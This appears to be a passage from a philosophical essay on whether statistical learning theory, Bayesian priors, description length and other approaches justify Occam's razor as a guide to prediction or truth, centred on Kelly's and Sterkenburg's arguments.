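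With thousands of measurements, the fit spreads the noise over thousands of tiny coefficients, and their effects mostly cancel out in a new case. But the method shrinks real effects too. If the outcome depended equally on all 1,000 measurements, a fit to 100 cases would recover only about a tenth of the signal. In 2020 Peter Bartlett and colleagues worked out when linear regression avoids this problem, and called the result *benign overfitting*. Roughly, the real signal has to lie in a few directions in which the data vary a lot, and there have to be very many other directions with little variation to absorb the noise. Neil Mallinar and colleagues argued in 2022 that fitting the noise makes many real networks somewhat less accurate without ruining them.

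Noise is neither necessary nor sufficient for harmful overfitting. A learner with a flexible hypothesis class can predict badly even from exact data, and a learner that fits every error in noisy data can still predict well.

Whether a learner overfits seems to depend on which of the many perfect fits it chooses. Mingard and colleagues tested this by varying the spread of a network's starting weights, which strengthens or weakens its bias toward simple functions. When the true function was simple, the networks with the weaker bias did much worse. Even in those networks, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function to appear before training. But there are so many complex functions that training usually ended on one more complex than the true function. When the true function was very complex, both kinds of network predicted poorly.

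Learning theorists disagree about how much of the older theory survives this. Sterkenburg wrote in the 2025 paper that the theory seems unable to explain how deep networks predict so well, but that its core ideas may still be essential to whatever replaces it. In *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson argued that established theory already accounts for benign overfitting and double descent. The bounds he relies on depend on the weight each hypothesis received before anyone saw the data, not on the size of the whole class. On that view, a network with enormous capacity can still have a useful guarantee if it favours hypotheses that turn out to fit.

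### Where randomness is still needed

The guarantee of 500 examples for the conjunctions holds without noise, but it requires random sampling. If somebody showed the computer only characters without tails, it couldn't learn from even a million exact examples whether a Q must have one. So the claim is right about learning theory's guarantees when it is worded broadly, in terms of randomness in the observations, but wrong when it is worded in terms of noise. Runge's example shows that a flexible curve can go wrong without any randomness, but it comes from polynomial approximation and doesn't provide a probabilistic guarantee for simple classes.

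The randomness can come from the experimenter instead of nature. Suppose a deterministic machine has 20 switches and works exactly when certain switches are on and certain others are off. An engineer who chooses settings at random can test 500 of them, find a rule of this form that fits all the results, and be 95% confident that it is right about at least 95% of settings chosen the same way. This is a modest but real argument for using a small class of hypotheses in a deterministic setting.

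The overfitting argument doesn't extend to the choice between Copernicus and Ptolemy. In Ptolemy's astronomy, each planet moves on a small circle whose centre travels around the Earth. For Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, the motion on the small circle has to stay in step with the Sun, and Ptolemy had to assume this separately for each planet. Copernicus needed only one assumption, that the Earth goes around the Sun once a year, and the match with the Sun follows from it for all three planets.

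The coincidence in Ptolemy's system would be just as striking if every observation were exact, so Norton is right to distinguish the case from model selection. Random sampling doesn't decide between the two systems. An astronomer could pick nights at random and check both systems against the planets' positions. A system that did well on those nights would probably do well on others from the same period, but both systems could pass this test and still disagree about what moves around what.

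Sterkenburg replies that Kelly's objections concern the scope of learning theory. This reply fits the astronomical case, but Sterkenburg concedes more than necessary to the narrower claim about noise, because the theory easily covers noise-free labels.

### One justification or several

The demand could be legitimate even though the factual claim fails. On its strongest reading, the demand is for one justification that covers every reasonable use of the razor, with or without randomness. Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, argues that scientists use the razor in a family of different ways, which gives a reason to doubt that such a justification exists. Biologists, for instance, infer that the common ancestor of today's birds had wings, because otherwise wings would have evolved many times. Other scientists infer a single cause behind two correlated events. Sober thinks that such inferences,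 where they are plausible, usually rest on empirical assumptions about the subject.

Different kinds of simplicity can also conflict. In one set of experiments, people removed food if they saw or heard a chimpanzee reaching for it, and the chimpanzees learned to reach in ways the people couldn't see. One interpretation is that the chimpanzees formed beliefs about what the people saw. Sceptics reply that the chimpanzees need only have learned from how people behave, which requires no further ability, since everyone agrees that chimpanzees can represent behaviour. Defenders of the first interpretation answer that it explains many experiments in the same way, while the sceptics need a different explanation for each. Both sides appeal to simplicity, so a general proof that simpler theories are better wouldn't be enough to decide between them.

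Norton goes further and denies that any universal principle of parsimony exists. Wherever simplicity seems to work, he explains the success by background facts. For AIC, the main one is the assumption that the model contains the true distribution, and the derivation doesn't require the world to be simple.

Kelly doesn't meet the strong demand either, and doesn't try to. In the 2005 draft, he says that the razor is a good idea for choosing among models with adjustable parameters but a bad one for inferring arbitrary computable functions. He considers it a merit of his account that it separates the justified uses of the razor from the spurious ones. Someone who accepts that some uses have no justification has little reason to object that learning theory covers only some of them.

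A weaker and more reasonable demand is that an explanation of how the razor helps find the true law should cover data both with and without probabilities. The puzzle about the line and the parabola can be stated without mentioning probability. It arises in the same form for a statistician with noisy data and for a researcher whose instruments give only a range for each reading, with no theory of how errors vary within the range. In the 2007 article, Kelly treats the two cases as versions of one problem and describes the model without probabilities as an approximation to the statistical case, in which real effects will probably show up once the sample is large enough.

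Even then, the weaker demand applies only to the razor as a means of finding true theories, so learning theory's account of prediction is no worse for not meeting it. Kelly wrote only that one "would prefer" a connection without randomness, and his point supports about that much.

The premise behind the demand is also open to doubt. The razor may feel as compelling without noise as with it, but that could be a habit carried over from noisy problems. If McIntyre is right that science gives only weak support to parsimony without noise, our confidence in the razor in deterministic cases may need correcting. To answer this, Kelly needs an argument that the razor helps a truth-seeker even when nothing is random.

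## Small classes, simple hypotheses and the reply from learning theory

In the 2005 draft, Kelly also argues that learning theory's guarantees give no reason to prefer simple rules, even to someone who only wants good predictions, draws every sample at random and does not interfere with the source of the data. The guarantees hold for this person, but they depend on how many rules a researcher chooses from, whatever those rules are like.

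### Short rules and small sets

Kelly's target is a theorem that Anselm Blumer and colleagues published in 1987, in a paper called *Occam's Razor*. They measured a rule's complexity by its length in a fixed binary code. Suppose a learner can always find, reasonably quickly, a rule that agrees with all the examples and is nearly as short as the shortest such rule. Blumer and colleagues proved that this learner will probably predict well after a manageable number of examples. They asked only for a nearly shortest rule because, for some kinds of rule, nobody knows an efficient way to find the shortest.

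The proof works by counting rules. There are fewer than 2³² strings of up to 31 bits, so at most about 4.3 billion rules can have descriptions that short. By the noise-free formula used for the handwritten characters, about 500 random examples are enough for 95% confidence that every such rule that fits all the examples misclassifies at most 5% of new characters. Description length matters here only because it limits the number of rules.

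Suppose that, before seeing any data, someone fills in 4.3 billion tables by tossing a coin. Each table gives a yes or a no for every one of the 1,048,576 possible characters. Hardly any of these tables can be described in much less than a million bits. But there are no more of them than there were short rules, so the same calculation would give the same guarantee for a table that agreed with 500 random examples. Kelly adds that a learner could satisfy the theorem by always choosing a rule close to some very long one, which is "hardly a resounding victory for simplicity."

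Judea Pearl noticed this nine years before Blumer and colleagues. In a 1978 paper, Pearl limited a language to sentences below a given complexity and showed that a rule that fitted the data became more credible as the limit tightened. But Pearl pointed out that any other set of the same size would have given identical results, so the role of simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis". Cosma Shalizi makes the same point about sparse sets of long computer programs in a 2010 note, *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*.

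Pedro Domingos, in *The Role of Occam's Razor in Knowledge Discovery* (1999), distinguishes two versions of the razor. In the first, simplicity is a goal in itself, mostly because people find simple models easier to understand, and he accepts this. In the second, simplicity leads to greater accuracy, and he rejects this as a universal principle. The learning theorists' result shows that if one rule from a small set fits the data well, it will probably continue to do so. It doesn't help a researcher choose the set, so it takes "good fortune" for the set to contain a rule that fits. For the coin-toss tables, the chance that even one of the 4.3 billion rules agrees with 500 examples is about 1 in 10¹⁴¹.

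Daniel Herrmann proved a theorem to this effect in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020). ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the kind of guarantee Blumer and colleagues proved.) Herrmann defines an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which chooses among the most complex hypotheses instead of the simplest, and proves that it needs no more examples. Herrmann argues that if the 1987 theorem justified the razor, this one would justify preferring complex hypotheses.

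Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that the Anti-Occam algorithm is not well defined. A code can describe the same rule in infinitely many ways, each longer than the last, so there may be no most complex descriptions to choose from. They add that a learner who starts with short rules and allows longer ones as examples accumulate will eventually include the true rule, whatever it is. Someone who picks an arbitrary set of long rules has to know in advance that the set contains the true rule or something close to it.

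This is a real advantage, but Keinath-Esmail and Louis acknowledge that it doesn't come from simplicity. Any other whole-number scale with a lowest value could replace length. The learner also needs more examples when the true rule is long. If the truth is one of the coin-toss tables, the formula requires more examples than there are characters. Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that the theorem doesn't justify the razor as a guide to what is true, and regard the philosophical passages in the 1987 paper as "decorative prose".

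Herrmann also complained that the theorem would be more impressive if it ran the other way and showed that every learnable class has a learner that finds short rules. Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt had proved something close to this in 1990, for classes in which a rule with a list of exceptions attached is still a rule of the class. Roughly, one can take any successful learner's rule and attach a list of the few examples it gets wrong, and the result is still short. In their proof, the length of the rule depended on the level of confidence required. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) removed that dependence. But these results show only that learners who find short rules exist for these classes, not that they do better than other learners.

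### Moving simplicity from rules to classes

Another problem with length is that it depends on the code. Kelly imagines one computer that reads the single digit 0 as an instruction to add one and a string of a million 1s as some very complicated function, and a second computer that does the reverse. The usual answer is that a program of fixed length can translate between them, so the two measures of length never differ by more than a constant. Kelly replies that the constant can be arbitrarily large, so there is always a computer that reverses the ranking of two theories.

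Sterkenburg accepts these criticisms for single hypotheses. He sees little prospect of a general mathematical definition of a simple hypothesis, and he agrees that a small class can consist entirely of complicated ones. He answers that learning theory supports a preference for simple classes, meaning those with low capacity.

The capacity of a class of hypotheses doesn't depend on notation. A researcher can describe a straight boundary in the plane by its slope and height, by its angle and distance from a corner, or by a serial number with a million digits. The lines can label a sample in the same ways under each description, so their VC dimension is always three.

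The philosopher Daniel Steel considered one way to lower the VC dimension by redescription: treating each pair of observations as a single item. But this also halves the number of items in the sample, so the researcher gains nothing.

Counting adjustable parameters can give a very different result. Suppose each rule answers yes at x when sin(αx) is positive and no otherwise. The class has one parameter, α, fewer than the straight lines have. Take the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. When α is π, the rule answers yes at all three. Adding 10π to α changes only the answer at 0.1, adding 100π changes only the answer at 0.01, and adding 1,000π changes only the answer at 0.001. So α = 101π gives yes, no, yes. The same method gives every pattern of answers on any number of points spaced this way, so the class has infinite VC dimension.

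Domingos took the sine curves as evidence that VC dimension doesn't measure simplicity. Sterkenburg thinks they are better evidence against measuring simplicity by counting parameters, since a class that can fit any pattern is, in one natural sense, maximally complex. That seems right for prediction. A researcher who finds a sine curve that fits a thousand such points perfectly has learned nothing about the next one, even though the curve has only one parameter.

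Vapnik drew a different conclusion from the same mathematics. In a 1998 book, he interpreted Occam's razor as recommending the explanation with the fewest features or free parameters. He found no theoretical support for this preference and wrote that the principle was "misleading and perhaps should be discarded" in statistical inference. Harman and Kulkarni are similarly wary and describe Vapnik's method as balancing fit against "something else".

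Vapnik, Harman, Kulkarni and Sterkenburg all accept that low capacity gives better guarantees, and they disagree mostly about whether to call it simplicity. But it matters which principle the theory supports, because people who appeal to the razor in science usually mean that one theory is simpler than another, and the theory of capacity doesn't rank single hypotheses. Sterkenburg suggests that ranking polynomials by degree may help to explain why preferring simple curves tends to work, since it happens to agree with the ranking by capacity, but he doesn't think this agreement justifies the preference.

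### An argument from ends to means

Sterkenburg's first argument for simplicity, from 2025, borrows its form from formal learning theory, Kelly's own field. Formal learning theorists fix a standard of success and ask what an inquirer needs to meet it. In a 1996 book, Kelly called such results "transcendental deductions", a phrase from Kant, because they identify the background knowledge that reliable inquiry requires. Sterkenburg reads the fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory in the same way. Its standard of success is a guarantee of coming close to the best rule in the class. This guarantee requires the class to have finite capacity, and it gets stronger as capacity falls.

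So if a researcher should want the guarantee, they should also keep the class simple. But a class with a single rule would leave nothing to learn, so Sterkenburg adds that the researcher should simplify only as far as existing knowledge allows.

In the handwriting example, the noise-free formula gives 95% confidence of an error below 5% after about 150 examples for the expert's 100 rules, 500 for all the conjunctions and 14.5 million for every possible way of sorting the characters. The expert's list needs the fewest examples, but the guarantee of a low error holds only if the right rule is on it. A researcher who doubts that it is should collect the extra 350 examples and consider all the conjunctions.

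Sterkenburg admits that the argument is of little use when our knowledge is too weak to justify any small class. This is common in modern machine learning, where engineers often choose a very flexible network without a detailed theory of the problem.

### Why no class is best everywhere

Learning theory's guarantees can only be model-relative because of the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer developed in the 1990s. Two possible truths can agree on every character in the sample and disagree about one outside it. The learner sees the same examples in both cases, so it gives the same answer about the extra character, which is right in one case and wrong in the other. Every possible way of sorting the characters can be paired with another like this, so every learner, averaged over all of them, is wrong about half of the unseen characters, whether it prefers simple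 rules or complicated ones.

Suppose a learner chooses among the conjunctions, but the true rule is that a character counts as a Q when it has an even number of the 20 features. Whichever features a conjunction looks at, about half of the characters it accepts will have an even number of features, so every conjunction has a risk of almost exactly one half. A learner who instead chooses among rules about whether the number of features in some group is odd or even would need only about 350 examples, but would do badly if the true rule were a conjunction.

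Domingos concluded that no argument could show that preferring simplicity is better in general. Sterkenburg agrees, but thinks the no-free-lunch theorems leave the learning guarantees intact. Empirical risk minimisation takes a sample and a class as inputs, and the guarantee is that it will probably find nearly the best rule in whatever class the researcher supplies. The theorems apply once somebody fixes the class, because every class suits some truths and not others. In the example, the first learner still gets a conjunction about as good as any other, but every conjunction is useless there.

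The learner would at least find this out. With 500 examples, the margin for the conjunctions is 0.16, so with 95% probability even the best-fitting conjunction would misclassify at least a third of the sample.

A sceptic could then ask what justifies the choice of class. Sterkenburg doesn't try to answer, and says that much of modern philosophy of science has given up looking for such foundations. Inquirers start from beliefs they don't currently doubt, and the useful question is how to improve on them. Formal learning theorists do the same when they take the background assumptions of a problem as given. Kelly's objection doesn't depend on demanding foundations either. He asks how the razor helps an inquirer who hasn't assumed that the truth is simple.

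### Trading fit for simplicity

Because so few problems come with a small class, Sterkenburg extended the argument in 2026 to *regularisation*, which means accepting a worse fit to the sample in return for lower complexity. He defends a version called structural risk minimisation, which lets the researcher start from a very large collection, such as polynomials of every degree, as long as it can be divided into a sequence of classes of finite capacity.

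No sample size can guarantee a rule nearly as good as the best polynomial when the degree is unlimited. But for each polynomial, structural risk minimisation guarantees that, with a large enough sample, the chosen rule will probably be nearly as good. The sample size needed depends on the polynomial but not on the sampling distribution.

Sterkenburg proves that empirical risk minimisation can't provide even this when the whole collection has infinite capacity. In the proof, there are twice as many possible cases as observations in the sample, and a third of the labels are wrong at random. About 60% of the observations involve cases that appear only once, and a method that minimises errors on the sample will copy the wrong labels among them. For any sample size, there is a distribution of this kind on which the method has more than a 2% chance of doing at least two percentage points worse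 than the comparison rule.

As before, the argument is that a researcher must give up some fit for simplicity to have these guarantees for a complex collection, and that the guarantees are worth having. Sterkenburg acknowledges that the first step isn't fully proved, because the theorem rules out only one method that ignores capacity. Another method, perhaps one that tests its rules on held-out data, could have similar guarantees.

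### The charge of begging the question

The researcher has to decide how to divide the collection into classes and how much weight to give each one, and these decisions determine the penalties. So the method may favour simplicity only because the researcher set it up that way.

The weights alone can make the margins differ. In one version of the method, from a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, every hypothesis has a class to itself, so all the classes have the same capacity and only the weights differ. With 1,000 characters and an overall 5% chance of failure, a rule with a weight of one half has a margin of 0.047, and a rule with a weight of one in a million has a margin of 0.094. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David suggest giving more weight to rules with shorter descriptions. They add that the bound holds for any weights the researcher fixes before seeing the data, so it gives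 no reason to think short rules predict better than long ones.

Forster and Sober had raised a related worry about AIC. On the five readings, the straight line beat the wavy curve with a score of −4.38. Suppose someone puts that exact wavy curve, with its coefficients filled in, into a class of its own. The class has no adjustable parameters, so it scores 0 and wins. Sterkenburg answers that the guarantees cover only classes fixed before sampling, like the expert's list of 100 rules.

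That deals with classes chosen after seeing the data, but not with the choice made beforehand. In 2022, Falco Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues studied this choice using two classes with no members in common, one of low capacity and one of high capacity. In a "simple world", the data come from a rule in the first class plus noise, and in a "complex world" from a rule in the second. They calculated how large a sample would ensure that structural risk minimisation and empirical risk minimisation each pick a rule from the correct class. The bound is better for structural risk minimisation in the simple world and for empirical risk minimisation in the complex one.

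Sterkenburg cautions that these are upper bounds on the sample needed, so they don't prove that penalising capacity slows learning in a complex world. The result still looks a lot like Kelly's stuck thermometer. It also addresses Kelly's question more directly than most results in learning theory, because success here means choosing the class that contains the truth, not just predicting well.

Norton attributes the successes of simplicity to background facts, and would say this must be so. Here the relevant fact would be that the researcher's way of describing and ordering the curves suits the domain. Keinath-Esmail and Louis reach a similar view of neural networks. They think the networks succeed because they favour simple functions and the data people care about happen to be highly structured.

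Sterkenburg argues that preferring simplicity can be a good strategy even for someone who has no idea whether the truth is simple. He adapts the argument from the statistician Peter Grünwald, who calls it *luckiness*. Suppose a researcher has 100 classes, each containing the one before, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. The researcher could minimise empirical risk over the largest class or use structural risk minimisation with equal weights. The table compares the second method's margin with the first's, depending on which class is the smallest to contain the best rule. The overall failure probability is 5%.

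| VC dimension of the class with the best rule | Margin compared with ignoring the divisions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 25 | 56% |
| 50 | 75% |
| 75 | 90% |
| 100 | 102% |

Dividing the collection adds only one term to the bound, for spreading the failure probability over 100 classes. That term is ln 100, or about 4.6 on the scale of VC dimension. The researcher gets a narrower margin if the best rule is in any of the first 95 classes, and otherwise a margin at most about 2% wider. Penalizing capacity therefore risks a slightly wider margin for the chance of a much narrower one if a small class turns out to be good.

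A researcher who loses the bet may be in trouble anyway, because the margin was already too wide to be useful and is now slightly wider. Sterkenburg replies that the researcher will probably know this. If the method selects a rule from a small class, the margin is narrow and the empirical risk is a good guide to the rule's quality. If it selects a rule from one of the largest classes despite the penalty, that is a sign that the classes don't suit the problem and the researcher should start again.

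I̶t seems fair to conclude that Sterkenburg avoids circularity.

The bet doesn't require believing that the truth is simple. But it would risk just as little if the researcher had filled the small classes with coin-toss tables, and it would succeed in the same way if one of those tables happened to be nearly right. The argument supports having some small classes and penalizing the large ones more, but it gives no reason to put the lines in the small classes and the wavy curves in the large ones. Sterkenburg accepts this, and says that the theory can't support advice such as always preferring a linear hypothesis to a quadratic one that fits equally well.

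### Simplicity and decisions

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, doubt that the razor is much use to decision makers. They directly criticize Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence, which gives more weight to performance in simple environments. They also discuss Sterkenburg's 2025 paper and note that it doesn't assume the truth is simple. They know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and they call the razor's broader relevance to decision making "obscure".

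Dominitz and Manski also question why a scientist should choose one hypothesis at all. Milton Friedman advised economists to use simplicity, among other things, to choose between hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. They reply that a scientist could instead report what each plausible hypothesis predicts.

Their main concern is missing data. Suppose 60% of the people in a survey answer a question about a new policy, and half of those who answer are in favour. Support in the whole population could be from 30% to 70%, depending on what the others think. The simplest hypothesis is perhaps that the people who didn't answer are like those who did, which gives 50%. Surveying more people with the same response rate will not show whether that is true. The range is more useful than the 50% figure to someone deciding whether to adopt the policy.

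Learning theory doesn't support the figure of 50% either, because the people who answered aren't a random sample of everyone. So Dominitz and Manski are right about this case. It resembles the two theories about nicotine stains, which also fitted the same data and called for different decisions. But their criticism is too broad if they mean it to cover prediction from random samples. A post office has to choose some rule for sorting letters, and capacity directly affects how far it can trust each rule's record.

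### How far the reply meets Kelly

Sterkenburg says that Kelly, in his 2008 and 2011 chapters, rejects the learning-theoretic argument essentially because he rejects the predictive framework. That is a fair description of Kelly's objections about true theories and about actions, but not of his objection about small sets, which he makes while taking the aim of prediction for granted. On small sets, Sterkenburg concedes Kelly's point about single rules and defends a different principle, about classes.

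In the 2026 paper, Sterkenburg compares the strategy of moving from simple classes to complex ones as data accumulate with Kelly's idea that simplicity keeps an inquirer on the straightest path to the truth. Both argue that a preference for simplicity is a good policy whatever the world is like, but Sterkenburg's goal is low risk, while Kelly's is finding the truth. Sterkenburg says that his argument concerns only predictive accuracy under a stable distribution, relies on randomness in the data and is "certainly not the full story about simplicity in science", for which he refers the reader to Kelly.

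The difference between the goals affects which classes count as simple. Suppose someone writes down two particular polynomials of degree 50 before seeing any data. As boundaries between yes and no, they form a class with a VC dimension of at most one, lower than that of the straight lines. Ranking theories by capacity alone would therefore mean preferring "the law is one of these two curves" to "the law is a straight line". Sterkenburg can say that background knowledge rules out such a strange class, and in practice it would. But then the preference for the line comes from that knowledge, and a researcher who doesn't know whether the law is a line or a parabola still has no reason from learning theory to think that choosing the simpler answer leads to the true one.

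## Earlier attempts to connect simplicity with true theories

A physicist who prefers a line to a parabola is usually claiming something about the law as well as predicting the next reading. Philosophers looked for reasons to believe such claims long before Vapnik's work, and Kelly reviews their attempts in the 2005 draft. He finds them all wishful, circular or irrelevant, and he considers the arguments from prediction irrelevant.

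Every emerald examined so far has been green. This fits the theory that all emeralds are green, but it fits equally well the theory that emeralds are green if first examined before 2050 and blue otherwise. Examples like this, which go back to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, suggest that even the best-tested theory has endless rivals that agree with all the data so far. Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham’s Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, quotes Kelly's conclusion that the razor "does the heavy lifting in scientific theory choice". If so, scientific realists have the most at stake, because their belief in any theory is only as well founded as the razor.

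The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Simplicity* distinguishes using Occam's razor to decide what to believe from using it to choose a working theory. An economist can adopt a simple working theory because it is easy to use, but a realist needs a reason to think the theory is true.

Sober's article *Parsimony* describes an easy case in which probability theory gives a reason to think the simpler theory is more likely to be true. If cause A was at work with probability 0.8 and cause B, independently, with probability 0.6, then the theory that both were at work has a probability of only 0.48. Someone who asserts A and says nothing about B is therefore more likely to be right. But scientists who use the razor usually go further and deny B. The theory that A was at work and B wasn't has a probability of 0.32, which makes it less probable than the theory that both were.

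### Testability, unity and explanation

Karl Popper thought that simple theories are valuable because they are easy to refute. Any two exact readings lie on some straight line, so it takes at least three to refute the theory that a law is linear. It takes at least four to refute the theory that the law is a line or a parabola. Popper advised scientists to try the more refutable theory first, because if it is false they will find out sooner.

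Other philosophers emphasised explanation. Isaac Newton calculated how fast the moon would accelerate if it fell to the Earth's surface. The answer matched the acceleration of falling bodies, so one force could explain both their fall and the moon's orbit. Michael Friedman held that a theory explains more when it leaves us with fewer independent facts to accept as basic. In 1965 Gilbert Harman, who later wrote *Reliable Reasoning* with Kulkarni, argued that scientists infer the theory that would best explain the evidence.

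Kelly calls it wishful thinking to infer that a theory is true because it has these virtues. The true theory might contain many unrelated constants and be very hard to test, however much we wish otherwise. Mayo-Wilson and Kelly conclude that simplicity should be a result of scientific inquiry, not a premise.

The charge doesn't quite fit Popper, who never inferred that simple theories are true. He thought they were less probable, because they rule out more. But he can offer no reason to believe a simple theory once it has passed its tests. The philosopher Wesley Salmon complained that people trust their lives to aerodynamics whenever they board an aircraft, while Popper's measure of a theory's success covers only its past performance. Preferring theories that are easier to refute also means preferring some absurd ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the theory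 that emeralds will turn blue at eleven tonight, which is easier to refute than the theory that they are green.

A defender of unity can reply that science aims at explanation as well as truth, and that a list of unconnected facts would not satisfy anyone. But scientists usually choose between a more unified theory and a less unified one, and the less unified one may be true.

Unity is sometimes evidence, though. Nearly all living things use the same genetic code, and in 1968 Francis Crick argued from this that they share an ancestor. Descendants of one ancestor would be expected to share a code, but if life had begun 27 separate times, a shared code would be a coincidence. This is a reason to believe the simpler theory, with one origin, and not just to wish it were true. *Parsimony* adds that Crick's argument depends on two biological assumptions, that many other codes would have worked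 and that a change of code usually harms the organism. If only one code were chemically possible, separate origins would have produced it too, and the shared code would favour neither theory.

### Equal chances for simple and complex theories

Bayesians hope to find something like Crick's argument in every choice between a simple theory and a complex one. They treat probability as a degree of confidence. Each theory starts with a *prior* probability. When evidence arrives, the researcher multiplies each theory's prior by the probability the theory assigns to that evidence, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

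The most direct way to build in Occam's razor is to give simple theories higher priors. The physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed writing each law as a differential equation and adding up its order, its degree and the absolute values of its coefficients. The prior halves each time this sum goes up by one. A straight line satisfies d²y/dx² = 0, so its sum is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and its prior is 1/16. A parabola satisfies d³y/dx³ = 0, so its prior is 1/32. Kelly objects that the same procedure could "explain" a bias towards anything, so it doesn't explain the bias towards simplicity.

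A subtler argument starts with no apparent bias. Suppose a simple theory S can be true in only one way, while a complex theory C can be true in ten ways, C₁ to C₁₀. A fair-minded researcher gives S and C a probability of 50% each and, having no idea how C would be true, gives each of its ten ways 5%. The evidence is then exactly what S and C₁ predict, and it rules out C₂ to C₁₀. Since S started at 50% and C₁ at 5%, S is now ten times as probable as C. With k ways instead of ten, it would be k times as probable.

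A Bayesian can argue that the evidence supports the simpler theory S over the more complex theory C, because S predicted the result outright, while C was compatible with nine other results and would have matched this one only by luck. *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* accordingly presents the razor as a consequence of deeper principles of probability.

Kelly answers that C₁ explains the evidence exactly as well as S does. It ends up less probable only because the researcher initially gave it a tenth of S's probability. Someone could just as fairly give all eleven possibilities equal probability.

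| | Prior, equal by theory | After the evidence | Prior, equal by possibility | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 50% | 91% | 9% | 50% |
| C₁ | 5% | 9% | 9% | 50% |
| C₂ to C₁₀ together | 45% | 0% | 82% | 0% |

Giving equal chances to one set of options can mean giving unequal chances to another. For example, a person who gives equal chances to blue and not blue, then divides the chance of not blue between red and yellow, has favoured blue over red.

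Under both priors in the table, the evidence multiplies the odds of S against C by ten, from 1:1 to 10:1 in one case and from 1:10 to 1:1 in the other. Kelly's alternative prior therefore changes the researcher's final opinion, but the evidence still favors S, which gives the Bayesian some support. However, the factor of ten comes from dividing C's prior probability evenly among the ways C could be true. A researcher who expected that C, if true, would be true in the first way would have found the evidence no less likely under C than under S.

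The same dependence appears in ordinary statistics. Suppose a researcher has 100 readings that average 0.15, with a noise variance of 1, and wants to compare the theory that the true mean is zero with the theory that it is not. The researcher has to decide how to spread the second theory's probability over the possible means.

| Even spread of possible means | Factor by which the data favour a mean of zero |
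|---|---|
| −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.8 |
| −1 to 1 | 2.6 |
| −10 to 10 | 26 |
| −100 to 100 | 260 |

The readings are the same in every row, but they slightly favour the complex theory with the narrowest spread and seem to establish the simple one with the widest. BIC is a large-sample approximation to this kind of calculation. As *Parsimony* explains, Schwarz derived it by assuming a flat spread over each model's parameters, and Forster and Sober objected that his result depended on how one writes the parameters. Later versions first use part of the data to set the spread.

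Bayesians reply that everyone needs some prior, and that dividing probability among theories is a reasonable way to choose one. The second point is stronger than it looks. Kelly's alternative, giving every possibility an equal share, works when C can be true in ten ways. But a slope can differ from zero in infinitely many ways, and spreading probability evenly over all of them gives a slope of exactly zero no probability. No evidence could ever raise that probability, because Bayes' theorem would multiply a prior of zero. Anyone unsure whether ashtrays have *any* effect on the lungs therefore has to reserve some probability for no effect.

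This is a good defence of the prior as a starting point for someone who takes the simple theory seriously. It doesn't meet Kelly's demand, because he doesn't say that the prior is irrational. He objects to a circular argument only because it would support any other bias equally well. Someone who reserved 99% of the probability for complex theories would obey the same theorem, and Bayesians still need to explain why that person is worse placed to find the truth.

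### Short descriptions

Information theorists have tried to find a prior that isn't a matter of choice. Jorma Rissanen's *minimum description length* principle treats a theory as a way of compressing data. For each theory, the researcher adds the length of the theory to the length of the data encoded with its help, then chooses the theory with the smallest total.

For example, recording 1,000 tosses of a coin takes 1,000 bits if the researcher assumes the coin is fair. If 700 tosses came up heads, a code designed for a coin with a 70% chance of heads needs only about 881 bits, plus about 5 to state the percentage precisely enough. The total of 886 is lower, so the researcher concludes that the coin is biased. With 510 heads, a code designed for a 51% chance of heads would save less than one bit and still need about 5 to state the percentage, so the researcher keeps the fair coin. The 5 bits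 are BIC's penalty for one parameter, expressed in bits. At its best, this approach determines exactly how much an added parameter must improve the fit to justify the extra complexity.

The related *universal prior* gives more probability to data that a short computer program could generate. Under certain conditions, choosing the shortest description is similar to Bayesian updating with this prior, so Kelly can again ask where the bias comes from, and the answer would have to be that short programs are special.

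A theory's length depends on the programming language, as the two computers that rank theories in opposite orders showed. If translating between two languages takes 100 bits, researchers who use them can give the same theory priors that differ by a factor of about 10³⁰. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some measures become independent of language as data accumulate, which partly answers the worry. Once one researcher's total favours a theory by more than 200 bits, the other's must favour it too. If the rival needs half a bit more for each observation, 400 further observations are enough. But until the bend shows up, a line and a very flat parabola need practically the same number of bits for the data, and the choice of language can decide between them.

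The researcher also has to turn observations into digits before any program can read them. In Goodman's example, an emerald is *grue* if it is first examined before 2050 and is green, or is first examined later and is blue. Suppose one laboratory records 0 for green and another records 0 for grue. If every emerald they examine is green, by 2049 both have the same file, a row of zeros. The shortest description of each file is "always 0", so both laboratories predict another 0 in 2050, but this means a green emerald for the first and a blue one for the second. Kelly argues that a bias that depends on how someone happens to encode the data can't indicate the truth behind the data.

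It is sensible to record green because nobody builds an instrument like the second laboratory's, which would need the date to report a colour. But that reason comes from what we know about instruments and emeralds, not from the length of descriptions. Machine-learning practitioners likewise adapt their coding schemes to the problem. In the abstract of *Ockham, Complexity, and Truth*, Kelly says that algorithmic information theorists claim to define simplicity but haven't explained why a bias towards it finds the truth better than other biases.

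### Providence and evolution

Many early modern scientists based the razor on a belief that nature is simple. Newton wrote that "Nature is pleased with simplicity", and Leibniz held that God had chosen the world that is simplest in its laws and richest in its phenomena. If they were right, the razor would lead to true theories. Kelly accepts that this argument is relevant and not circular, but thinks its premise is far more doubtful than the theories it would support.

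Some philosophers and machine-learning researchers appeal to evolution instead. On the most plausible version of the argument, animals that generalised badly from experience tended to die young, so the survivors' sense of what is simple fits the world they lived in. This could explain why people are good at judging which fruit is ripe or where a thrown stone will land. Kelly objects that none of our ancestors faced questions about quarks or the early universe. We would have to choose the simplest extrapolation to suppose that a talent shaped by one set of problems extends to all others, and that is the principle we wanted to justify.

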